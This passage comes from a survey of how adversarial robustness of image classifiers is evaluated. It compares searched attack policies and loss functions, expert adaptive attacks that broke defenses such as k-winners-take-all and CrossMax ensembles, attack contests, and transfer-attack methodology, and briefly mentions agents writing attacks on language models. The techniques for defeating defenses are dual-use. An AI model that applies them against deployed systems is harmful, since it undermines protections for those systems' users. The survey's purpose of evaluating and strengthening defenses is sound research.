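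Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble directly on the model that was then first on the 8/255 list. They report that this ensemble reduced the model's accuracy to 46.3%, while the ensemble built on the older model reduced it to 66.53%. If that is right, using the older model made the attack about 20 points weaker. But the 46.3% figure is probably a mistake. The new ensemble consists of four well-known attacks, two of which are part of AutoAttack, and no CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's April 2026 list has a best-known score anywhere near 20 points below its standard one.

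### Policies searched on each defense and policies carried over

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares an attack tuned on each defense with one tuned elsewhere. The attacks run in sequence, each starting from the image the previous one produced. After each attack, the program reduces the total change to the image if it exceeds the limit.

A program searches for the best sequence of attacks, called a policy. For each position in the sequence, it chooses an attack, one of eight perturbation sizes and one of eight step counts. With six attacks and the option of doing nothing, there are about 90 million policies of length three. A genetic algorithm keeps the policies that cause the most images to be misclassified in the fewest steps, then recombines and alters them. The search on CIFAR-10 uses 4,000 training images, and the final scores come from the 10,000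 test images.

Mao and colleagues searched for one policy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and used it on every defense. They also ran a new search on each defense. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was as follows:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Policy carried over | Policy searched on this defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| TRADES | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
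| Pre-Training | 54.92% | 54.82% | 54.69% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |
| MMA | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
| JEM | 8.15% | 7.47% | 7.28% |
| PCL | 0.28% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They apparently searched for the shared policy on the first model, which would explain why its last two scores are the same. On the other six, a fresh search beat AutoAttack by an average of 0.41 points, and the shared policy beat it by 0.30, about three quarters as much.

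They also tested the shared policy on six other models with standard adversarial training. Three were different architectures trained on CIFAR-10, and the other three were trained on CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN (photos of house numbers), respectively. The policy kept about 82% of the gain that a fresh search achieved.

On ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 policy lowered the accuracy of two models by 1.7 and 2.1 points more than AutoAttack did at the 4/255 limit, and a new search lowered it by only about 0.1 points more. Mao and colleagues tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, so 0.1 points is one image. They attribute the larger gains on ImageNet to its larger images and additional classes. AutoAE also gained the most on ImageNet, but Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack did not. This may be because AutoAE and the CIFAR-10 policy both rely on MultiTargeted.

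Statistical theory wouldn't have predicted such good results, because with 90 million candidates and one development model, the worst-case bound on the error is 3.3, too large to rule anything out. The choice of policy does matter, since the best of 100 random policies left 52.09% accuracy and the genetic algorithm's policy left 49.18%, apparently on the development model. The results were probably this good because adversarially trained models have similar weaknesses. The searches on the six other architectures and datasets all produced policies that begin with MultiTargeted, and one of these searches, on a DenseNet, returned exactly the shared policy.

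Mao and colleagues conclude that their policies don't overfit to a dataset or an architecture, but they say there is no guarantee that a policy will transfer to a different defense. They recommend a stronger and more varied list of candidate attacks to make transfer more likely.

### Searching for a loss function

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, leave PGD unchanged and search for a better loss. Their program builds formulas from the logits, the correct label and the constants 0 and 1, using a set of 12 operations such as addition, the exponential function and softmax (which turns logits into probabilities). It starts with 100 random formulas and scores each by how many of 1,000 images a ten-step PGD attack breaks with it. Over 50 generations, it keeps the better formulas, recombines them and makes random changes.

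They first ran the search separately on each of ten models from six papers. On each model, the best formula beat the best of three handmade losses (cross-entropy, the plain margin and DLR) by 0.2 to 1.6 points. But a single search can fail. When they repeated the search 15 times on each of six models, only 65 of the 90 runs beat the best handmade loss.

Xia and colleagues then simplified the winners into five formulas and tested these on seven other CIFAR-10 models. One of the five, with $p$ for the list of logits, is

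$$\exp\big(-\max\,\mathrm{softmax}(p+2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5p))\big)$$

This formula doesn't contain the correct label. Its value rises when the highest probability falls, and until the attack succeeds, the correct class has the highest probability.

On each held-out model, the best searched loss beat the best handmade one by 0.8 to 2.3 points at the 8/255 limit. These figures slightly overstate the gain because each uses the best of ten combinations of a searched loss and an attack, chosen after testing. But the weakest of the five searched losses, used with ordinary PGD, beat the best handmade loss by an average of 1.0 points. The searched losses also worked at limits of 10/255 and 12/255, although the search used only 8/255.

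This is the largest average gain on held-out CIFAR-10 models in any of these studies, but the comparison is only with attacks that use a single loss. Yang et al. and Liu et al. report AutoAttack scores for four of the seven models. On those four, the best searched loss was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 points higher. But it used far less computation, so the formulas could still be useful as parts of an ensemble.

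### Attacks written by language-model agents

Adaptive AutoAttack repeats its search for each defense, and the agents in AutoAdvExBench write a separate attack for each one, so neither tests whether a finished attack generalizes to new models. *Claudini* (2026) tests this, but only for attacks on language models. Agents wrote new attack programs while testing them on a few models, and the best programs also worked on models that weren't used during development.

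### How the designs compare

| Study | Development pool | Held-out pool | Shared families | Shared images | Gain on held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 CIFAR-10 models, perhaps also Pre-Training | 7 or 8 CIFAR-10, 3 CIFAR-100 and 2 ImageNet models | All adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 test images in at least some of the training | 0.04 to 0.40 points over AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0 to 0.05 elsewhere |
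| Liu and colleagues | 1 CIFAR-10 model per limit | 44 models on three datasets | Apparently all adversarially trained | None, since construction used training images | Usually under 0.1 points over the best known score |
| Mao and colleagues | 1 CIFAR-10 model per limit | 6 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, plus other limits, architectures and datasets | Mostly adversarially trained, with JEM and PCL as exceptions | None on CIFAR-10, since the search used training images | 0.08 to 0.68 points over AutoAttack on the six CIFAR-10 models |
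| Xia and colleagues | 10 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models | 7 CIFAR-10 models | All adversarially trained | Unclear | 0.8 to 2.3 points over single-loss attacks |

The pools overlap across studies. One network, trained with extra unlabelled images, appears in all four, as a development model for Yang and colleagues and a held-out model for the other three. Liu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues also took their CIFAR-10 development models for the 8/255 limit from the same software library, and the two groups may have used the same network. Adding up the held-out models in the table would therefore overstate the number of independent tests.

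AutoAE provides the best evidence that an attack tuned on one adversarially trained model works on others. Its held-out pool is the largest, the construction images were separate from the test images, and most of the held-out models ranked above the one used for construction. But these results give no evidence that AutoAE would work on other kinds of defense, and it might do poorly on them because it has no gradient-free attack. Yang et al. and Xia et al. also tested only adversarially trained models, so their results don't support any wider claim.

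Only Mao and colleagues tested models that went beyond adversarial training, JEM and PCL. JEM trains the classifier to model the images as well as their labels, and PCL forces the classes apart in the network's internal features. The shared policy did slightly better than AutoAttack on both, but AutoAttack had already reduced accuracy to 8.15% on JEM and 0.28% on PCL, and even PGD had brought both below 10%. These defenses were so weak that almost any reasonable attack would have carried over to them.

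A failure to generalize would also have been hard to see among the adversarially trained models, because good attacks on them differ by only a few tenths of a point. The choice of attack mattered far more for the less common defenses in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation. None of the four studies held out a defense that looked robust under AutoAttack but that a later attack broke.

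## Defenses that passed the standard test and were then broken

The experiments with held-out models tested little besides adversarial training. For other kinds of defense, most of the evidence comes from experts who study one published defense and design an adaptive attack for it. If their attack succeeds where a standard one failed, comparing the two can show what the standard attack lacked.

### How expert attackers chose their targets

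Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. They found that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. This rate covers every defense of that kind at the conference, although nine is a small number. The six defenses they broke completely kept at most 9% accuracy under attack without added adversarial training. AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so these defenses had passed only the tests that their designers chose.

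In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked 13 defenses from ICLR and two other leading machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate an idea clearly, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They chose k-winners-take-all because it is designed to destroy gradients. They chose ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, because its designers had tested it thoroughly and judged it sound even though similar defenses had failed. They initially expected another defense, a set of adversarially trained detectors, to withstand their attacks.

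"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports results for all 13 defenses selected at the start, and its attacks weakened every one. Most kept almost none of their claimed robustness. One version of a detector-based defense kept more, falling from 55% to 37%. Mixup inference, which blends the image with other images before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, but the same network scores 42.5% without it.

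Nearly all designers were running adaptive attacks on their defenses by then, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often poorly adapted. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense and had not changed it to suit the new one.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine recent defenses that adjust the image or the network during classification in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. RobustBench's rule against optimization loops excludes such defenses. The reported robustness was too high for all nine, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Four made an already robust network weaker, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Each defense took 2 to 518 times as long to run as the network alone.

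One of those four was the neural ODE block that also appears on RobustBench's leaderboard. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, both directly and by transferring images from the original network. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. A transfer test of this kind gave 60.9% accuracy on 1,000 images. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to raise the loss on every image before transferring it, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the original network's 53.9%.

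These results show that serious failures exist, but not how common they are, because experts tend to pick defenses that look unusual or suspicious, and failed attacks are probably less likely to be published. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they tested, but they had deliberately chosen defenses based on different ideas, whereas most RobustBench entries are variants of adversarial training. The 2018 series comes closest to measuring a failure rate, but it covers only one conference in one year.

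### k-winners-take-all

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 for an adversarially trained version of its defense. Its gradient-based attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The paper also transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest attack possible without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and transfer attacks between them often fail.

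They developed their own attack in four steps:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted how the logits changed near an unaltered image. The values stayed roughly constant, then jumped, even when the image changed by no more than 0.1%. The threat model allows changes about 30 times as large.
3. They concluded that the gradient describes only the small plateau around the current image and doesn't show which direction raises the loss over a longer distance.
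4. They estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations and followed that slope for 100 steps.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 when a colour value is four levels below its current value and 1.6 when it is four levels above, with many jumps in between. The loss rises overall, but it may slope downwards between the jumps on either side of the current value. PGD would then lower the value, while an attack that averages over nearby values would raise it.

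The new attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, so the added component had weakened the network. The attack took a lot of computation, about two million evaluations of the model per image.

AutoAttack had already shown that most of the claimed robustness was false. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports 5.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same network. The k-winners-take-all model on RobustBench, which has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, is probably a different network. AutoAttack overstated robustness by about 5 points on the first network and at least 11 on the second.

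AutoAttack's development pool seems to have had few or no other models whose loss jumps over such short distances. The four networks on which Croce and Hein compared step sizes in detail all used ordinary adversarial training. K-winners-take-all was in their re-evaluation and may have influenced their choice between targeted and untargeted attacks. But neither kind averages the slope of the loss over a neighbourhood, as the attack that worked does, so including the model couldn't have led them to that attack unless they had also tried a suitable candidate.

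### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. The defense makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and stacks them into one input. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it slightly and changes its contrast and colour.
2. Small classifiers make predictions from several inner layers of the network. An attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves the inner layers still seeing a dog.
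3. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it. For each class, it then uses a score that is high but not the highest, such as the third highest.

Suppose an attack on an image of a dog fools the third of three layers, so that the layers give dog and car logits of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20). The average logits are 3 for dog and 8.7 for car, so averaging wrongly picks car. After CrossMax's first subtraction, the pairs are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. If CrossMax then uses the second-highest score for each class, dog gets 0 and car gets −1, so dog wins.

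Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best models of the time. They also found that attacks on their model produced changes that a person could recognize as features of the target class. They took this as further evidence of robustness, because many robust models behave the same way.

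Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained new models with the released code, because the larger models behind the highest claims weren't public. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset and averaged the results of ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
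| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapted Auto-PGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both adapted attacks together | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the randomness. Replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average while computing the attack strengthened it more than any other single change on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12.4 points. Zhang and colleagues then tested the resulting images on the full defense, so the lower accuracy applies to it. They conclude that CrossMax masks the gradients. This is likely because the layers that supply the decisive scores keep changing as the image changes.

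The final scores are uncertain by several points because they come from only 100 images, but the drop on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points. The original models with adversarial training may be more robust than the retrained ones, but outsiders could not test them.

AutoAttack's development pool apparently had no model that combined random inputs with a vote among layers. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized defenses, so the 61.8% comes from using AutoAttack on a kind of model its maintainers don't consider it reliable for. Banning randomness might not be enough, though, because a version of CrossMax without random inputs could satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules and still mask its gradients.

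An existing test would have revealed the problem without a new attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack code from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness.

Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the first version of the re-evaluation had an error. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Over twenty stages, colour values could therefore change by up to 160/255, which is 20 times the limit.

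The original results were invalid because the attack did not obey the limit. A measured score is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack does so. The table gives the figures from Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack. Fort maintains that the defense keeps some robustness under a properly limited attack. A score of 10.9% is consistent with that but far below the original claim. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

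### Searching for an attack on each defense

Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that automates part of an expert's work. They turned the common techniques of existing adaptive attacks into parts that the tool can combine. It can choose the attack method and its settings, the loss function, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or using an approximate gradient for a layer that has no useful one.

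For each defense, the search works like this:

1. Run Auto-PGD on many altered copies of the network, each with a layer removed or an approximate gradient in one place, and keep the copy that gives the best attack.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model uses the earlier results to suggest the next combination.
3. Test the best 16 on 200 images, then the best four on 400, and keep the winner.
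4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

The program computes adversarial examples on the altered network but counts a success only if the original defense also gets the image wrong.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 models. On ten of them, the tool broke an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images, though these figures include two searches with larger budgets. With the normal budget, it gained at least three points on nine models, and its largest gain was 38.1 points. Four of the 24 models combine another model on the list with an added component, so not all of them are independent defenses.

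On the other 14 models, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack differed by less than 0.7 points. AutoAttack was stronger on three, by at most 0.37 points. On five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained, Adaptive AutoAttack's scores ranged from 0.08 points lower than AutoAttack's to 0.02 higher. The attacks it found usually ran faster than AutoAttack on the 14 models, but searching for them took extra time.

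The search's largest gain over AutoAttack was on a defense that can reject suspicious images. Its accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under the normal search, and 26.87% when the search looked for eight attacks instead of three. Another large gain was on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Its accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the normal search, but fell to 17.70% when each attack was allowed 30 seconds per image. Without that longer time limit, the close agreement between the first two scores would have looked like good evidence of robustness.

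Searching for an attack directly on the model under test is a legitimate way to score it, because tuning the attack cannot push the measured score below the true one. However, the winning attack was developed on only that model, so its success is no evidence that it would work on another. A benchmark can avoid this problem by searching again for every new model, but in Yao and colleagues' experiments, a search took between 40 minutes and about 26 hours on one graphics card. Scores from searches with different budgets may also not be comparable, as the k-winners-take-all result shows.

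Whether the search procedure itself works on new defenses is a separate question. Yao and colleagues tested this on three defenses for which experts had designed attacks that were missing from the search, in one case because they removed the necessary method:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Search | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Defense that can reject images | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks | 31.6% |
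| Detector based on noise and distance to an error | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The search came close to the experts' results on two defenses and beat them on the third when it had more attacks. A relatively weak attack it found succeeded against the noise-based detector because it didn't make the classifier suspiciously confident. These defenses aren't fully held out, because the search's designers had learned from earlier expert attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues.

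### The dispute over automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defense. They attacked 13 defenses using only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also used existing techniques to break the defense they attacked, and they warn that AutoAttack alone is not enough.

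Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, argue only that a standard attack accurately measures the robustness of most models that satisfy their three rules, and they still encourage adaptive attacks on those models. They accept that defenses outside the rules need to be evaluated individually.

Yao and colleagues take a position between the two. They say a program can do much of the trial and error, but experts still have to invent new kinds of attack. They also acknowledge that their list of techniques will always be incomplete.

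The tiny differences on adversarially trained models support RobustBench's position. The nine test-time defenses also support it, since they all break its rule against optimization loops and the robustness reported for each was too high. K-winners-take-all and MeanSparse are evidence against it, because RobustBench accepted both and AutoAttack overestimated their robustness.

The best evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' view is how much the successful attacks differ. Croce, Gowal and colleagues needed eight different combinations of techniques to attack nine defenses. But eight of the nine attacks used some form of Auto-PGD, which suggests that a program could cover many cases by trying different additions to one strong attack.

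Standard attacks were enough to expose some of the 13 defenses. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 5.40%, the noise-based detector to 6.25% and an ensemble trained for diversity to 4.14%. Tramèr and colleagues cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, at a smaller perturbation limit, just by tripling PGD's step size. A fourth defense, which replaces the usual training loss, appears to be the one that AutoAttack had reduced to zero in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that tuning is always necessary is therefore too strong for detecting a badly exaggerated score. It is more defensible for getting an accurate score, since their tailored attacks still reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on several of these defenses.

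Tramèr and colleagues published in 2020 and Yao and colleagues in 2021, before language-model agents could write attacks for research code. In the 2025 AutoAdvExBench results, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses. That is evidence against banning the word "automated" completely, but it doesn't show that agents can replace experts, and newer agents could perform very differently.

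It is hard to know when a benchmark's standard attack is unreliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes researchers who treat five common warning signs of masked gradients as a conclusive test. A defense can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

Researchers can also see a sign of gradient masking and misread it. One of the 13 defenses combines several networks through an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by half the full scale, and they cited the fall in accuracy as evidence that the defense did not mask its gradients. But a change that large can turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier could be correct more than about 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues recognized the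 result as a sign of masking, found numerically unstable calculations in the code, and reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5% at the usual limit on the attacker's changes.

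## Contests with hidden models and tests of transfer attacks

Attack designers who pick their own held-out models can unintentionally pick ones on which their attack works. A contest avoids this if the organizers choose the final models and keep them secret until the entries are in.

### The 2017 contest

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organized for the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). The contest had three tracks: one for defenses, one for attacks that cause any error, and one for attacks that must produce a particular wrong label. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defenses, so they had to compute adversarial examples on other models and hope these would transfer.

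The hidden pool was the other teams' defenses. To prepare, teams had 1,000 labelled photographs, some baseline models and three optional trial rounds. For the final round, the organizers used 5,000 photographs that had never been public. One baseline defense came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Its designers released the model after the first round, so attackers could then study it directly.

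Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. For each batch, the organizers set the maximum change at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels per colour value, and they trimmed any change that exceeded it. An attack $a$ in the any-error track received the score

$$\frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(x_k))\ne y_k\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of defenses, $N$ is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the defense gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. Defenses earned the share of images that they labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks. The final round had 107 defenses and 156 attacks. Programs that failed on some images didn't count towards other teams' scores, and the published point totals imply that 105 defenses and 145 attacks counted.

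After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each entry's result against its single worst opponent:

| Entry | Rank by average | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense by TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% correct | 11.8% correct |
| Defense by Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% correct | 53.6% correct |
| Attack by TSAIL | 1 | 78.2% fooled | 13.6% fooled |
| Attack by Sangxia | 2 | 77.7% fooled | 34.1% fooled |

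TSAIL's winning defense uses a neural network to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the team trained it on 14 kinds of attack. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% because most attacks in the contest were weak against it, but at least one reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The lower figure describes its robustness much better, since a measured score is only an upper bound.

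The attack ranking has a similar weakness. TSAIL beat second-placed Sangxia by half a point on average, but Sangxia's attack was far more reliable on its hardest defense. A user who needs an attack that works on an unfamiliar model might reasonably prefer Sangxia's.

Kurakin and colleagues plot the best entry's lead over the best baseline in each round but not each team's rank, so it is unclear how well the trial rounds predicted the final ranking.

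Two contests followed in 2018. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes one with the same three tracks and the same limits on perturbation size and time. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) describes the other, which let attackers query individual defenses so that they could fit an attack to each one. This tests the defenses harder, but a defense is no longer held out from an attack that was fitted to it.

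### The 2021 contest

In 2021, Tsinghua University and Alibaba ran a contest for white-box attacks alongside a workshop at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, describe three stages:

1. Teams attacked 15 public models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset.
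2. The organizers ran the top 100 teams' attacks on 15 secret models, again 13 and two, with the same images.
3. The top 20 teams each chose two attacks for a final test on the same secret models, with 10,000 images from each dataset.

The attack program could use a hidden model's gradients and logits while it ran, but its designers couldn't adjust it to that model. The perturbation limits were the usual 8/255 and 4/255. Each attack could use an average of 100 gradient computations and 200 runs of the model per image, and had to finish attacking all the models within three hours on one graphics card. The score was the share of misclassified images, averaged over the models.

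More than 1,600 teams took part. These are the final top six:

| Team | Public models | Hidden models, same images | Drop from public to hidden | Hidden models, more images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 52.53 | 50.93 | 1.60 | 51.104 |
| UM-SIAT | 52.39 | 50.65 | 1.74 | 50.961 |
| S3L | 52.13 | 50.56 | 1.57 | 50.955 |
| BorderLine | 52.40 | 50.69 | 1.71 | 50.895 |
| Kanra | 52.18 | 50.65 | 1.53 | 50.888 |
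| BalaBala2020 | 51.89 | 50.55 | 1.34 | 50.887 |

Changing the models left the six teams in the same order, except that UM-SIAT and Kanra tied on the hidden models. Changing the images affected the order more, moving S3L from fifth to third and BorderLine from second to fourth. The gaps were only hundredths of a point, though, and some teams may have chosen a different attack for the last stage.

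All six teams scored 1.3 to 1.7 points lower on the hidden models than on the public ones. This is not evidence of overfitting, because the hidden models may be more robust. The first team's lead over the sixth also shrank, from 0.64 to 0.38 points, so part of its advantage on the public models may not have carried over. Scores for an ordinary PGD attack on both pools would help separate these explanations, but Dong and colleagues give none for the hidden pool. The table also leaves out any team that did well on the public models and then fell out of the top six.

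The hidden models were a mild test of transfer. All 30 models had used adversarial training, and six of the 15 hidden ones came from papers that had also supplied a public model. S3L found that the adversarially trained models it tested behaved much alike. About half the images were easy to attack and 40% were nearly impossible, so the teams were competing mainly over the remaining 10%.

BorderLine's results show that the better attacks differed little in score. On the public models, plain PGD scored 46.18, and more varied starting points raised the score to 51.76. The team's other improvements together added only 0.64 points.

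According to *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, an entrant's account, teams knew from the start that hidden models would count, so they had a reason to avoid settings that worked only on the public models. One team, UM-SIAT, looked for settings that it could change slightly without much effect on the results. Its program also ran a short trial attack on each model and used the outcome to decide whether to aim at particular wrong labels.

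At least one contest attack has done well elsewhere. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a contest entry, which is unrelated to Yao and colleagues' similarly named search tool. On five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.06 to 0.10 points below what AutoAttack reached, using about a sixth as many gradient computations. One of the five networks appears to be a hidden model from the contest.

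### Why a transfer attack needs two pools

A transfer attack needs at least two models, a surrogate to compute the adversarial example on and a target to try it on, while a white-box attack can run on just one. Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with ten plain gradient steps. These fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer on only 7.5%.

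A transfer attack is meant to represent an attacker who cannot test anything on the target before attacking it. Researchers who try several settings and report the one that fools the targets most often have used information that this attacker wouldn't have. Because the targets influenced the choice, they belong to the development pool and are not held out, even if they are separate from the surrogates.

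Suppose a researcher computes adversarial examples on one surrogate, randomly distorting the image before each gradient, and tries three strengths of distortion on two targets:

| Distortion | Target 1 fooled | Target 2 fooled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Medium | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Strong | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Choosing by the average success rate across both targets gives medium distortion and a reported success rate of 50%. If the researcher instead chooses on one target and tests on the other, the average success rate is 35%. Strong distortion works best on Target 1 and fools Target 2 on 30% of images, while weak distortion works best on Target 2 and fools Target 1 on 40%. Using the same targets for choosing and testing therefore made the attack look 15 percentage points better.

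Every adversarial example counted in the 50% figure is real, and the figure is accurate for those two targets. It is misleading only if it is used to predict the result for a third target.

The average over target models can also include the surrogate. Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over 13 models, one of which is the ResNet-50 surrogate. On that average, a single large gradient step beats ten small ones by 2.6 points (30.3% against 27.7%). Without the surrogate, the lead grows to 7.0 points (28.7% against 21.7%), because the ten-step attack is much stronger than the single-step attack on the surrogate.

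### The same few ImageNet models

Many studies of transfer attacks on ImageNet have used the same few models, mostly from the Inception and ResNet families. The 2017 contest probably helped to establish this choice. TSAIL's winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), keeps part of the direction from earlier steps and averages the logits of eight surrogates. Seven were Inception or Inception-ResNet networks, some of them adversarially trained, and the eighth was a ResNet.

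Later researchers used several of the same networks as targets. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested its attack on six models. Three were top defenses from the contest. The other three, an ordinary Inception v3 and two adversarially trained relatives, had been surrogates for TSAIL's attack. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) used only networks from the Inception family and from VGG, an older convolutional design. In 2026, Wang and colleagues added four transformers and five defenses as targets but still used ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Their 1,000 images appear to be the development set from the 2017 contest.

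Testing on the same models makes new results comparable with old ones, but it can make an attack look more general than it is. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested GAPF, which trains a neural network to generate perturbations. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAPF reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 to 7.2%, a VGG-19 to 6.2% and an Inception v3 to 14.6%. Two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, kept about 86%, so someone who tested only on the three older networks would have overestimated how well GAPF transfers.

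### What changes under equal settings

Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, includes more than 30 transfer attacks. It uses ten ImageNet models as both surrogates and targets. Five are convolutional networks, four are transformers and one has another design. The attacks are tested on 5,000 images that all ten models classify correctly, and they may change each colour value by at most 8/255. The benchmark reports the targets' accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

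Many earlier papers had added a new idea to a simple iterative attack and compared the result with that simple attack alone. Li and colleagues first built a stronger starting point by combining several known ways of varying the image with a momentum method. They then added each new idea to both versions:

| Added method | Simple attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
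| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |

These are averages over all ten surrogates. All three methods change the loss so that it depends on the surrogate's inner layers. Each helped the simple attack a lot, but only ILA++ still helped the stronger one, by less than a point. FIA improved the simple attack by 11.5 points but weakened the stronger one by 11.7, so a researcher who tested it only on the simple attack would have missed the harm and recommended it.

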